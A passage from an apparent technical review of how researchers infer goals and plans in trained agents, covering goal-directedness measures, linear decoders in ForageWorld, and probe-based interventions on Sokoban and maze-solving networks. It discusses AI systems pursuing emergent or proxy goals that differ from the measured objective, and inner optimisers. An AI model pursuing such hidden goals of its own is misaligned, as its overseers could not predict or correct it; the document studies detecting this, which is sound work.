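Emergent goals violate the assumption that the observer knows what the agent is maximising. Bellot and colleagues consider an AI that pursues its own idea of health instead of the measured outcome. If a good measured outcome also counts as good by the AI's standard at least 90 per cent of the time, the worst cases become −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the AI's standard relates to the measured outcome, both worst cases become −1.

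These limits apply to guarantees, and a researcher may still predict well without one. The bounds allow for every world model that fits the data, but training doesn't produce all of them equally often. Brown and Young, for example, could predict most of their maze agents' preferences between unfamiliar objects. Such success depends on regularities in how networks learn, which an observer has to discover by experiment.

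### Scoring a proposed goal

Some researchers measure how strongly a system pursues a goal instead of identifying which goal it has. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) builds on Dennett's intentional stance to define maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), which measures how well a proposed goal predicts what the system does.

For a proposed goal, written as a utility function $U$, they consider every level of success an agent could achieve. At each level they take the most random policy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes nothing beyond the goal and the level of skill. The measure takes whichever of these policies best predicts the real agent's decisions and compares it with guessing at random:

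$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi'(D \mid \mathrm{Pa}_D) - \log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right].$$

Here $\pi'$ ranges over those most-random policies and $D$ over the agent's decisions, $\mathrm{Pa}_D$ is the information available at each decision, and $|\mathrm{dom}(D)|$ is the number of options.

MacDermott and colleagues calculate this for a mouse that finds cheese on its left or right with equal probability and goes towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best predictor gives the mouse a 0.8 probability of going towards the cheese, and its average log-probability is $0.8\ln 0.8 + 0.2\ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$. Random guessing gets $\ln 0.5 \approx -0.69$, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. That second mouse would score zero if the proposed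 goal were "go right", because it goes right only half the time.

If the cheese is always on the right, a mouse that always goes right scores 0.69 both for "get the cheese" and for "go right", so the score doesn't distinguish the two goals. A mouse that avoids the cheese 80 per cent of the time scores 0.19 for getting it, the same as a mouse that gets it 80 per cent of the time, because their behaviour is equally predictable. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random performance a negative sign would fix this. The maximum score also grows with the number of decisions, so a high score for a long life in ForageWorld wouldn't be comparable with one for a single choice.

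MEG can help to find an unknown goal. MacDermott and colleagues extend it to a class of utility functions, from which it selects the one that best predicts behaviour. The researcher still has to supply the class, and MEG cannot distinguish between goals that predict behaviour equally well. In ForageWorld, it could compare "return to the nearest patch" with "return to the richest patch" more directly than the regression on patch choices does. This would depend on being able to compute the best-predicting policies for a world that large, and the published experiments are small.

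A low MEG score may mean that the agent has little interest in the goal or little ability to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to remove the effect of ability. They define goal-directedness as

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_c^*}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\pi_0}]},$$

where $R_\pi$ is the agent's actual performance, $R_{\pi_0}$ that of random actions, and $R_{\pi_c^*}$ the performance it would achieve if it made full use of the abilities it has. An agent with limited ability can therefore score 1 by doing its best.

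In one task, a language model builds the tallest two-block tower it can. Each measurement of a block is noisy, so taking several gives a better estimate of its height. Everitt and colleagues first test how accurately the model estimates a block's height when that is its only task, then simulate the towers it would build if it measured equally well while building. Suppose random choices give towers of 15 cm on average, full use of the model's ability would give 17 cm, and its actual towers average 16.5 cm. The model has gained 1.5 cm over random choices out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

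Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025, and most were not fully goal-directed. The models often took too few measurements when measuring was only part of the task, and prompts meant to motivate them helped only somewhat. Newer models may do better, but the result shows that a model can have an ability without fully using it.

This measure can't find an unknown goal, because the experimenter chooses the task and tells the model to do it. It is hard to apply to ForageWorld for the same reason. An experimenter can't tell a ForageWorld agent to walk back to a patch, and so can't measure its navigation separately from its goals. The experimenter could make the agent hungry and leave food in only one place, but the measurement would then rely on a guess about the agent's goal.

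### What internal data could add

Bellot and colleagues attribute their bounds to the observer not knowing the agent's world model, so reading that model directly should narrow the bounds. If the medical AI's internal states showed that it expected treatment 1 to work better with the second drug, an observer could predict its choice. *General agents contain world models* (2025) gives some reason to expect such a model to exist. It proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals, its policy must encode a world model. The proof covers only agents that see their whole environment, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random.

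Neither result settles much about ForageWorld. The method recovers the model by giving the agent many different goals and inspecting its actions, but ForageWorld's agents don't take instructions. *General agents contain world models* also stresses that the theorem shows the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses the model to plan.

Internal data can also help distinguish mistaken beliefs from goals. An agent that walks to an empty patch may want something other than food, or it may wrongly expect food there. If its hidden state represents the patch as full of food, the second explanation becomes much more likely. Arghal and colleagues use a language model's decoded beliefs this way.

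But the same ambiguity can arise inside the network. Suppose a researcher finds a unit in the corridor agent that becomes more active as the agent moves right. Since the food was always on the right, the unit might track the food, the end of the corridor or the reward the agent expects. To conclude that the unit measures how good the situation is, rather than how bad, the researcher has to assume that the rest of the network acts to raise the unit's activity. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument still applies, because a full account of the hidden state describes the same policy in more detail, and researchers can divide that policy into a goal and a planner in more than one way.

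The extra detail does give the researcher more to test, because two networks that produce the same path down the corridor may use different internal steps. The researcher can put the food on the left and see whether the unit's activity follows it. If it does, the researcher can set the activity directly, without moving the food, and see whether the agent changes course.

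## Decoding position and plans from the agent's internal state

In the corridor example, the researcher watches a single unit, but trained recurrent networks usually spread information over many units. Researchers therefore train a small model, called a decoder or probe, to predict a variable such as the agent's position from the whole hidden state. If the decoder is accurate on data it was not trained on, the hidden state contains information about that variable, though the policy may not use it.

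### How the ForageWorld decoders work

Simmons-Edler and colleagues recorded the 512-number hidden state $h_t$ and the agent's true position at every step, then fitted a linear decoder:

$$f(h_t) = A h_t + b, \qquad A \in \mathbb{R}^{2\times 512},\; b \in \mathbb{R}^2.$$

Each time offset $\Delta t$ has a separately fitted decoder, which receives only the agent's present hidden state and outputs a pair of coordinates. The target is the agent's position 50 steps earlier when $\Delta t = -50$ and 50 steps later when $\Delta t = 50$.

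Ridge regression chooses $A$ and $b$ to minimise

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert Y^{i}_{t+\Delta t} - f(h^{i}_t)\rVert^2 + \alpha \lVert A \rVert^2,$$

where $Y$ is the true position and $N$ the number of recorded steps. The second term penalises large coefficients. Without it the problem may have no unique solution, because some units stay inactive for whole episodes. If the rows of $H$ are the hidden states and the rows of $Y$ the positions, both with their means subtracted, the solution is

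$$A^\top = (H^\top H + \alpha I)^{-1} H^\top Y.$$

If a unit never changes, $H^\top H$ has a row of zeros and cannot be inverted unless $\alpha I$ is added to it.

The score is the root-mean-square error in grid squares. The chance baseline is the agent's average displacement from its starting point, because a decoder with no information could always output the starting point and be wrong by the agent's distance from it.

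A careless choice of test data can make a decoder look far better than it is. Berg (2025) shows this in *Spatial Representation Learned in the Recurrent Memory of Artificial Neural Agents*, a master's thesis. Berg also co-authored the ForageWorld paper, and the thesis applies the same kind of decoder to agents with an LSTM, a different recurrent network. Berg first split the steps of a single episode at random, using 75 per cent for training and 25 per cent for testing. The decoder then appeared to predict the agent's position 1,000 steps ahead, which is hardly believable.

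Neighbouring hidden states are almost identical while distant ones differ, so the decoder can in effect infer the time step from the hidden state. If steps 500 and 502 are in the training set, the decoder can estimate the agent's position at step 501 by interpolating between them. From the same hidden state, it can also estimate the position at step 1,501 by interpolating between the positions at steps 1,500 and 1,502, even if the hidden state contains no information about space.

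Fitting one decoder to 30 episodes reduced the problem, but predictions 1,000 steps away still beat chance. Berg also split each episode by time, fitting on the first 75 per cent and testing on the rest, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues do. With this split, the error approached the baseline at long offsets but stayed below it within about 100 steps in either direction.

This split is a sound precaution, though the test steps still come from arenas that the decoder has partly seen. Simmons-Edler and colleagues varied the number of arenas to check that the decoders weren't relying on features of particular ones. Leaving whole arenas out of the fitting would be a stricter test. The split may also understate what the hidden state contains. Agents mostly explore early in an episode and revisit patches later, so the decoder is fitted on one kind of movement and tested on another.

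### What the decoders found

The main result is that Simmons-Edler and colleagues could decode the agent's allocentric position (its location relative to a fixed point in the world, here the starting point) better than chance up to 50–100 steps into the past and the future. The future limit is roughly the number of steps to the agent's next meal.

In the laboratory's April 2026 post, Simmons-Edler and colleagues make stronger claims than the paper does. They write that the agent plans its returns to patches "up to hundreds of timesteps ahead", but no published decoding result extends that far. They also describe the decoding as highly accurate for "at least" 50–100 steps, while the paper describes it as "above chance" for "up to" that many. They give the figure of hundreds of timesteps when discussing the patch-choice regression. That regression uses data from the agent only 50 steps before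 each meal, so it can't show whether the agent decided earlier.

Berg reports that the agents travel back to places they haven't seen for hundreds of steps, so their memory can last that long. This doesn't show that they plan that far ahead, because an agent that remembers a patch it saw 800 steps ago may have decided to return to it only a moment ago.

Decoding also improved over training. Agents die sooner early in training, so Simmons-Edler and colleagues compared only steps 1,000 to 6,000 of each arena to keep the amount of data similar. But early agents also stayed near the starting point, which lowers the baseline error and leaves the decoder less room to beat it. Some of the improvement relative to chance may therefore come from later agents travelling further.

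Position was somewhat easier to decode in pruned networks than in fully connected ones. A unit matters to the decoder only if it has a sizeable coefficient and its activity varies, so Berg measured the contribution of unit $i$ to the $x$-coordinate as $|A_{1i}|\,\sigma_i$, where $A_{1i}$ is the unit's coefficient and $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of its activity. For example, a unit with a coefficient of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 contributes 0.2, less than the 0.4 from a unit with a coefficient of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.8. The 50 units with the largest contributions gave nearly the full accuracy, and the 50 with the smallest gave none. This test, which Berg calls a lesion analysis, removes units only from the decoder's input, so it can't show which units the agent needs.

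Simmons-Edler and colleagues also report that the decoders for past and future positions use partly separate units, and that the two sets diverge at longer offsets and are more clearly separated in pruned networks. Berg, however, found more overlap in the pruned network than in the dense one. The difference between the GRU and the LSTM might explain the disagreement, or the coefficients may be unstable, since ridge regression can divide weight between correlated units in many ways.

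Even a clear separation between the decoder weights for past and future positions would be weak evidence for distinct systems of memory and planning. Suppose the hidden state encodes only the agent's current position and velocity, which can be decoded with weights $A_p$ and $A_v$ respectively. If the agent moves at constant velocity, the decoder for $\Delta t$ steps ahead has weights $A_p + \Delta t\,A_v$, and the one for $\Delta t$ steps back has weights $A_p - \Delta t\,A_v$. The two sets of weights grow further apart as $\Delta t$ increases, although the network stores no memories or plans.

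### The loss that trained position into the network

The agents encode their position because the designers trained them to. The position-prediction loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}} = \mathbb{E}_t\left[\lVert \hat{p}_t - p_t \rVert_2^2\right],$$

where $\hat{p}_t$ is the network's estimate of its position relative to the starting point and $p_t$ is the true value. Training minimises this together with the PPO objective. The simulator supplies $p_t$ only for calculating the loss. The agent never observes it, so it has to work out its position from its own movements and what it sees, a process that biologists call path integration when it relies on movement alone.

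The small output layer that produces $\hat{p}_t$ reads the same hidden state as the policy. It is a decoder trained alongside the agent, and training adjusts the recurrent network to make this decoding easier. Fitting a ridge regression to current position afterwards largely repeats the same decoding. Simmons-Edler and colleagues chose the weight of the loss, 0.025, partly for the quality of the position encoding it produced.

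The most informative experiment in their neural analysis was training agents without the loss, which reduced decoding of past and future positions to chance. Berg's LSTM agents without the loss also failed to encode position accurately. This is reassuring about the decoder, because it shows that ridge regression can't extract position from just any foraging network with 512 units. But it also shows that reward alone didn't produce this spatial code.

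Calling the position code emergent is therefore misleading. Simmons-Edler and colleagues acknowledge that their agents don't seem able to encode position with the PPO objective alone, yet they list allocentric encoding among the agents' features that people normally associate with explicit world models. Their later post describes the position loss as the one change they made specifically for this domain, and notes that most animals track their position in some way. That is a good reason to include the loss, but the decoder still found a variable that the agents had been explicitly trained to encode.

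Two of the smaller findings are also to be expected given the loss. Decoding should improve over training because the loss is applied throughout, and position should be encoded relative to the starting point because the loss is defined that way. If this encoding helps explain why agents so often return to the start, as the researchers suggest, then that behaviour stems partly from the designers' choice of loss.

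Agents trained without the loss scored worse in large arenas but moved much like the standard agents, so the exploratory loops and direct returns don't seem to depend on a position code that a linear decoder can read. Berg found a larger difference between the LSTM agents. Those trained with the loss ranged further from the start than those trained without it, and returned more often to places where their position estimates were poor.

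An agent trained without the loss might encode position nonlinearly. It might also track something more useful than its distance from an arbitrary starting point, such as the direction of the last good patch. Training decoders for the direction and distance of patches the agent has already visited would test this. If they succeeded in agents trained without the loss, that would be much stronger evidence for an emergent goal than any of the present decoding results, because the agent would have learned to represent a possible target from reward alone.

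### Maps that no loss asked for

Agents can also develop spatial memory when no training objective requires a map. In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans and colleagues trained simulated agents to reach a point at given coordinates in unfamiliar buildings. The agents sensed only their own movement, yet succeeded about 95 per cent of the time. A decoder could reconstruct a rough floor plan from their hidden states.

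The decoded layout is better evidence of emergence than the ForageWorld result because it was not a training target and it describes the surroundings, as a map ordinarily does. The ForageWorld decoders recover only the agent's own coordinates, so they don't support the "internal maps" that Badman and colleagues attributed to these agents. Simmons-Edler and colleagues could not log the exact locations of all the trees, rocks and lakes, which limited their study of landmarks.

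Still, Wijmans and colleagues gave their agents a target's coordinates, so tracking position was close to being part of the task. ForageWorld gives no coordinates, and agents can find food in other ways. Together, the two results suggest that reward can produce a readable spatial code when the task requires one, and that the need may be too weak in ForageWorld.

Berg also tried building a spatial code into some agents by adding modules modelled on grid cells, neurons in the mammalian brain that fire in a hexagonal pattern as the animal moves. The modules did not improve the decoding or change the learning curves. In one version, several modules had firing patterns that could have helped to locate the agent, but the LSTM units most correlated with them were not the ones that contributed most to decoding position. In another, the network learned to send the modules an almost constant signal,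 which made them useless.

### A predictable future without a plan

A simple example shows how predictable a steady walker's future position can be without any plan. Imagine an agent that walks a square per step and has a 2 per cent chance of turning left or right at each step, with both directions equally likely. The chance that it is still going straight after $n$ steps is $0.98^n$. Its expected progress in the original direction is

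$$\sum_{k=1}^{n} 0.98^k = 49\,(1 - 0.98^n),$$

because after the first turn any further movement forwards or backwards cancels out on average.

| Steps ahead | Chance of having walked straight throughout | Expected progress in the original direction |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 16 squares |
| 50 | 36% | 31 squares |
| 100 | 13% | 43 squares |

An observer who knew only this agent's position and heading could predict where it would be in 50 steps considerably better than chance, even though the agent has no destination. In ForageWorld, sleep makes prediction even easier because a sleeping agent doesn't move.

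The decoders may be able to predict future position without using the agent's heading. Suppose an agent is typically 30 squares from the start, a decoder locates it to within 8 squares, and it moves 15 squares over the next 50 steps. Using its decoded current position as the prediction for 50 steps ahead gives a typical error of $\sqrt{8^2 + 15^2} = 17$ squares, if the decoding error and the movement are unrelated. A baseline that always guesses the start has a typical error of 30 squares. The decoder would appear to predict the agent's position 50 steps ahead only because the agent can't get very far in that time.

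Berg tested whether the decoder could predict the agent's displacement from its current position, instead of its future position in the arena. The error stayed around chance for nearly all offsets. The only clear exception was the last 20 steps, where the hidden state held some information about where the agent had just come from.

This result says more about the future-position decoder than it might seem to. Ridge regression is linear in its targets, so if the same data and penalty $\alpha$ are used throughout, the displacement decoder is exactly

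$$f_{\Delta t}(h_t) - f_0(h_t),$$

the decoder for future position minus the decoder for current position. If this difference predicts displacement no better than chance, then the future-position decoder has no useful information about which way the agent is going to move. It succeeds by knowing roughly where the agent is now.

Simmons-Edler and colleagues similarly report that decoding of what they call egocentric position stayed at chance in every model. They define this position once as relative to the agent's body orientation and elsewhere as relative to the agent itself. The test is probably the same as Berg's. If the coordinates also rotated with the agent's body, the subtraction above would not hold exactly, but a failure to decode the agent's movement relative to itself would still weaken a claim about planned routes.

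The failure is evidence against one simple form of planning, in which the agent stores its own location and its destination in the same coordinates. If both were linearly readable, the direction from one to the other would be too. The agent might still plan in ways this test would miss. The network could encode the destination nonlinearly, or plan only when the agent leaves a patch, in which case averaging over every step of eating, sleeping and dodging predators would hide the signal.

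### The controls that are missing

A fairer test of planning would measure how much the agent's hidden state improves predictions of its future on test data, compared with predictions based only on its true position, heading, recent actions and whether it is asleep. ForageWorld's logs contain all of these variables, so the test wouldn't require training another agent.

An improvement wouldn't prove planning, because the hidden state might contribute a memory of a wall or predator that will force the agent to turn. The best time to test for planning would be just before the agent turns towards a known patch outside its view. If a decoder could predict which of two equally distant patches the agent was about to visit from its hidden state, but not from its movements up to then, persistence of motion could not explain the result. The agent would at least have chosen a destination, though not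 necessarily a route.

Another control comes from research on language models. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), Hewitt and Liang gave each word an arbitrary label and trained probes to predict those labels, which a probe can only do well by memorising them. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the arbitrary one. Researchers can learn little about a network from a probe with low selectivity.

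A control for ForageWorld could pair the hidden states from one episode with the agent's path in another. Shuffling individual steps would be too easy a control, because it would destroy the smoothness that made Berg's first decoder give misleading results. But pairing episodes seems less urgent than the first control, because a linear decoder has only 1,026 coefficients, the split by time limits how much it can gain from memorising, and its failure on agents trained without the position loss already shows some selectivity.

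Simmons-Edler and colleagues look for planning inside the network because it is difficult to recognise in behaviour. They find it striking that the network contains any information about the future, since the agent had no world model and no training objective for planning. Other researchers have reported planning in recurrent agents in simpler worlds, where the task required it. Simmons-Edler and colleagues also suggest that planning may be a matter of degree, happening alongside other computations instead of in a separate process, which is why they call it implicit.

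This is a reasonable hypothesis, and the agents' direct walks to distant patches need explaining. But training included an objective for current position, and a hidden state that contains current position will also contain information about the near future. If that is enough to count as "implicit planning", almost anything that tracks its own location plans implicitly. The published decoding doesn't yet distinguish an agent that compares possible futures, or even one that holds a destination and steers by it, from one that only knows its current position.

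### Scoring known goals against animal brains

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, applied a version of the missing control to recordings of nine fruit flies walking on a ball in the dark. Activity in a small brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right, 8 to 15 seconds before the turn. To check whether this reflected something internal, they tested how well the fly's movements during the same period predicted the turn. Movement alone gave 60.5 per cent accuracy and neural activity gave 66.5 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Most of the accuracy above chance could therefore be obtained from behaviour alone.

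The study's simulated flies also had known goals, unlike agents whose goals must be inferred. The researchers trained each one with no external reward and one of 20 intrinsic objectives, such as seeking out surprising observations or varied experiences. They then compared the agents' behaviour and internal activity with those of the real flies. One agent's turns were 92.2 per cent predictable from its movements alone. If its hidden state had predicted those turns equally well, researchers without the behavioural comparison could have mistaken its repetitive habits for foresight.

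The closest match to the flies came from an objective called "Diversity Is All You Need" (DIAYN). It gives the agent a set of numbered skills and rewards it for making each skill lead to recognisably different situations while keeping its individual actions varied. The DIAYN agent's turns were 74.7 per cent predictable from its movement and 82.1 per cent predictable from its internal activity. Both figures are higher than the flies', but the ratio of the second to the first is the same, about 1.10.

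The higher internal figure could come from the agent's current skill rather than from planning a turn. The network receives the number of its current skill as an input at every step, and each skill has its own tendency to turn left or right. If the decoder was fitted to several skills together, it could do well by recognising the skill. Kutscher and colleagues similarly suggest that the activity reflects a lasting strategy more than any particular upcoming movement. A persistent tendency to turn left makes future left turns predictable, just as steady walking makes future position predictable.

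The method builds on 2025 work by Keller and colleagues on a virtual zebrafish, whose behaviour they divided into only two broad states, active and passive. In both species, a good match makes an objective a candidate explanation of the animal's behaviour, but it can't show that the animal has that goal, because an untested objective might match as well or better. Nine of the 20 fly objectives produced agents that never turned or turned only one way, so there were fewer than 20 serious candidates.

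### What the same tools find in a microprocessor

An agent's designers know its reward and its weights, but they don't know how it works, so they can't check whether a decoder's explanation is right. Jonas and Kording avoided this problem in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017) by applying neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers understand completely. They simulated every transistor of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and game consoles, while it ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

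The methods found plenty of structure in the chip's activity. For example, the activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the pixel just displayed, much as some neurons respond to particular stimuli. Yet those transistors have no special role in brightness, and the correlations didn't reveal how the chip processes information. A linear decoder could presumably have predicted brightness from the transistors' activity, and a researcher might have concluded that the chip represents brightness.

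Simmons-Edler and colleagues cite this study in support of examining behaviour together with neural activity. They also argue that if neuroscience's tools can't explain an artificial agent whose every unit can be inspected, they can't be much use for understanding brains. That makes ForageWorld a good place to test the tools, and is a reason to hold the results to a high standard.

Jonas and Kording also disabled transistors one at a time and found some that were essential to one game but not to the other two. Each of these performs a small operation that only one of the games happens to use, so it would be a mistake to call one a Donkey Kong transistor. An experimenter who disables part of a foraging agent and finds that the agent no longer returns to patches could make the same mistake about that part, unless they also predict where the agent should go instead.

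## Changing the internal state to test what drives behaviour

A decoder can find information that the policy never uses. Suppose two hidden units both become active when food lies to the east, but only one of them affects the agent's next move. Their recordings look identical, so ridge regression gives them equal weight. A researcher can tell them apart by raising each unit's activation in turn while the agent runs and seeing which one sends the agent east.

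An intervention is a deliberate change to an agent's internal state, made to see whether its behaviour changes as predicted. The prediction is important because, as with the microprocessor's transistors, disabling a part doesn't by itself reveal what it does. If a researcher writes a location into an agent's memory and the agent walks there, despite never having eaten there, a stored location is very probably guiding it.

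### A Sokoban agent with a readable plan

The most thorough tests of this kind come from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained a model-free agent to play it for 250 million steps, after which the agent solved 97.3 per cent of unseen levels. The reward was 1 for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, with a small penalty for every step. Because the agent was rewarded directly for getting boxes onto targets, that goal is not emergent. The researchers wanted to know whether the agent had learned to plan, since nobody had specified how it should work out its moves.

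They count an agent as planning if it forms plans (sequences of possible future actions), evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

The agent's network was a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. Its memory has the same layout as the board, and each of its three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. The network updates these numbers three times before each move. These updates, called ticks, let it keep computing while the board stays the same.

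Bush and colleagues guessed that the agent would store a plan as labels on squares. For each square, they trained probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The correct labels depend on what the agent does later, so the researchers could fill them in only after the episode ended.

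Each of the simplest probes read the 32 numbers for one square in one layer, while baseline probes read the board. The probes were scored by macro F1, which gives each of the five labels equal weight, so a probe can't score well by predicting "never" for every square. Averaging the published scores for the five labels gives 0.86 for the agent's movements in the best layer, against 0.23 for the baseline. For box pushes, the averages are 0.93 and 0.25. When the probes could read a 3 × 3 patch, the baselines rose to 0.46 for movements and 0.52 for box pushes, compared with 0.90 and 0.95 for the probes that read the network.

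The baselines saw only one square or nine, though, while the network's activations for a square already combine information from much of the board. A model that read the whole board and predicted the agent's moves might have done much better than either baseline. The gap shows that the network has computed something that isn't visible locally, which could be a plan or a good guess about where boxes usually go.

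A better sign of planning appeared when the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five steps, giving it 15 ticks before it could act. The probes' predictions of its later moves improved over those ticks. The agent and the boxes were standing still, so the improvement can't be explained as it might be in ForageWorld, where a decoder can seem to predict the future because the agent can't get far from where it is now.

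Bush and colleagues also designed levels with a trap. A box sits next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the near box onto the near target earns a reward at once but seals the corridor. If the agent searches backwards from the far end, it should need more time to discover the trap when the corridor is longer. With corridors of 2, 6, 10 and 14 squares, the agent had to stand still for 0, 1, 2 and 3 steps to solve at least half the levels.

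### Writing a different plan into memory

To test whether the agent used these stored labels, Bush and colleagues changed them. A linear probe has a vector $w_k$ for each label $k$, and the more the memory of a square points along that vector, the more confidently the probe gives the square that label. If $g$ is the memory of one square, the intervention is

$$g' = g + w_k.$$

The researchers built 200 levels in which the agent could walk to the boxes by a short or a long path, and 200 in which it could push one box along a short or a long route. Without intervention, the agent took the short option. They then added the vector for "never" to every square on the short option, and the vector for the appropriate direction to the first square of the long one. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent took the long option and still solved the level. For comparison, they repeated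 the test with random vectors of similar length.

| What the edit steers | Layer | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's path | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% (32.7) |
| The agent's path | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% (36.8) |
| The agent's path | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% (37.9) |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% (13.9) |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% (25.8) |
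| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% (5.4) |

The random vectors did surprisingly well. Each figure is an average over five sets of vectors, so a standard deviation larger than the average means the sets behaved very differently. At layer 3, at least one random set must have sent the agent the long way in most levels. Random vectors probably work because much of the edit consists of disturbing the memory of the short path. If the agent no longer treats that path as usable, it has only the long one left.

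Another experiment by Bush and colleagues supports this reading. When they left the short option alone and edited only the start of the long one, the success rate fell, much more for the agent's path than for the box's. So much of the success above 90 per cent came from discouraging the agent from one path, which is a less specific effect than giving it another. The 80.6 per cent success rate for boxes at layer 3 is lower but more convincing, because random vectors almost never had that effect.

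The most revealing edit made the agent better at the game. Bush and colleagues took 200 trap levels that the agent solved only when it had extra time to stand still. They added the vector for the agent stepping into the corridor at the corridor's mouth. When they made this edit at layer 2, the agent often solved the levels without extra time. To do so, it had to push the near box out of the way first, although the edit did not involve that box. Changing a later part of the plan had therefore changed the agent's first move, which one would expect of a planner but not of an agent that only follows a direction or a habit.

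### How the network builds and discards routes

The conditions that the agent forms plans and that they influence its actions are therefore well supported, but there is less evidence that it evaluates them. Bush and colleagues show examples, in levels they designed, where the decoded plan changes from an obvious route to a longer one because the obvious route wouldn't work. In other examples, they removed a wall partway through a level to open a shortcut, and the agent sometimes failed to change its plan. They also found that the plans became readable during the same part of training in which the agent began to benefit from standing still. But many things improve early in training, so this is weak evidence that one depends on the other.

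Better evidence of evaluation comes from the weights. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) studies another DRC network, trained for 2 billion steps. The network's memory has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. The paper identifies 59 of these as path channels. A high value at a square in one of them means, for example, that the agent will push a box right from there.

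The network builds a route in stages. Its input weights first activate the path channels next to boxes and targets. Other weights then extend these fragments of a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. The weights for continuing straight are larger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue straight. When a route runs into a wall, the network produces negative values that spread back along the route and erase its last few squares, so that an alternative can grow. If two directions are active on the same square, the stronger suppresses the weaker.

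Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing stage by making the negative values positive. In one level, the plan then ran through a wall. Over many levels, the change kept the neighbouring part of the plan from fading in 85.1 per cent of cases in the channels for distant moves, and in 48.9 per cent in those for moves within about ten steps. This is good evidence for the evaluation condition, since the network represents what lies at the end of a route and discards the route if it leads nowhere. The evaluation is narrow, however, because it mostly checks whether a route connects a box to a target.

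They also erased what the channels had stored from one step to the next, so the network had to recompute their values from the latest board. Doing this to the 59 path channels lowered the rate of solved levels by 57.6 per cent, while doing it to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5 per cent. The number of channels doesn't fully explain this difference, because doing it to a random 37 of the path channels still lowered the rate by 41.3 per cent.

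The same network contains information that is readable but less useful for control than it appears. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to change the agent's next move by editing its memory at 10,000 moments. Editing the channels for box movements worked 86.3 per cent of the time, and editing along the vectors of a probe for box movements worked 82.5 per cent. For the agent's own movements, editing the channels worked 53.2 per cent of the time and editing along the probe's vectors only 20.7 per cent. They attribute the probes' lower success to the weight that probes also give to channels that merely correlate with the plan. The channels for the agent's movements score lower than those for boxes because they affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box.

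The 20.7 per cent is far below the success rate above 90 per cent that Bush and colleagues had with a similar probe, but differences between the tests may explain the gap. Bush and colleagues edited several squares at every step and gave the agent a whole episode to choose between two complete paths. Taufeeque and colleagues counted single moves in ordinary play.

### A preference that ordinary levels can't reveal

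Taufeeque and colleagues' agent loses reward with every step, so it should prefer short routes, and in ordinary levels it usually takes them. To find out why, the researchers wrote two unfinished routes for the same box into the network's memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network completed both and kept the longer one. When the researchers left three squares to complete on the longer route and two on the shorter, the network kept the shorter one.

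The network keeps whichever route connects first, or the more strongly connected one if both connect together, and apparently has no stored preference for short routes. Routes grow one square at a time, so the shorter one normally connects first. "Take the first route that connects" is therefore a proxy for what the reward favours. Moving boxes and walls would rarely distinguish this rule from a preference for short routes, because neither route has begun to form when an ordinary level starts. This is a strong reason to look inside the agent. However, the finding comes from a single handmade level, and the network would seldom reach the state tested there by itself.

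Taufeeque and colleagues go further and present their agent as an example of the internal optimiser that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. The network does search internally, but it is less clear that it explicitly represents the objective, which the definition also requires. Taufeeque and colleagues themselves attribute the preference for shorter routes to the speed at which plans grow, not to a score attached to each plan. They think the path channels resemble a value function, but the values in these channels don't fall as routes get longer, whereas the reward does.

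### Moving the goal inside a maze agent

In an earlier study, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) tried to change where an agent was going. The agent came from Langosco and colleagues' cheese mazes and had learned to head for the top right corner as well as for cheese. They found 11 channels, about halfway through the network, that tracked the cheese's location. Each channel is a coarse map of the maze, with high values near the cheese.

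Raising the values at another place on these maps could draw the agent there, as if the cheese had moved. Changing a single number was sometimes enough. The researchers describe their control as partial. The agent also tended to go to the corner, so changing the values that mark the cheese probably wouldn't override that tendency every time. They also concluded that the network holds the same goal information in several channels, so editing one copy may leave others in place.

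The edit to the maze agent's network comes close to supporting the bold claim about goals, that something inside the agent represents the goal and drives its actions. It is weaker evidence of planning than the Sokoban studies, because an agent can be drawn towards a marked place without working out a route. But the maze agent's behaviour had already shown two separate goals, and the edit tied one of them to a particular part of the network.

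### Making a well-fed forager act hungry

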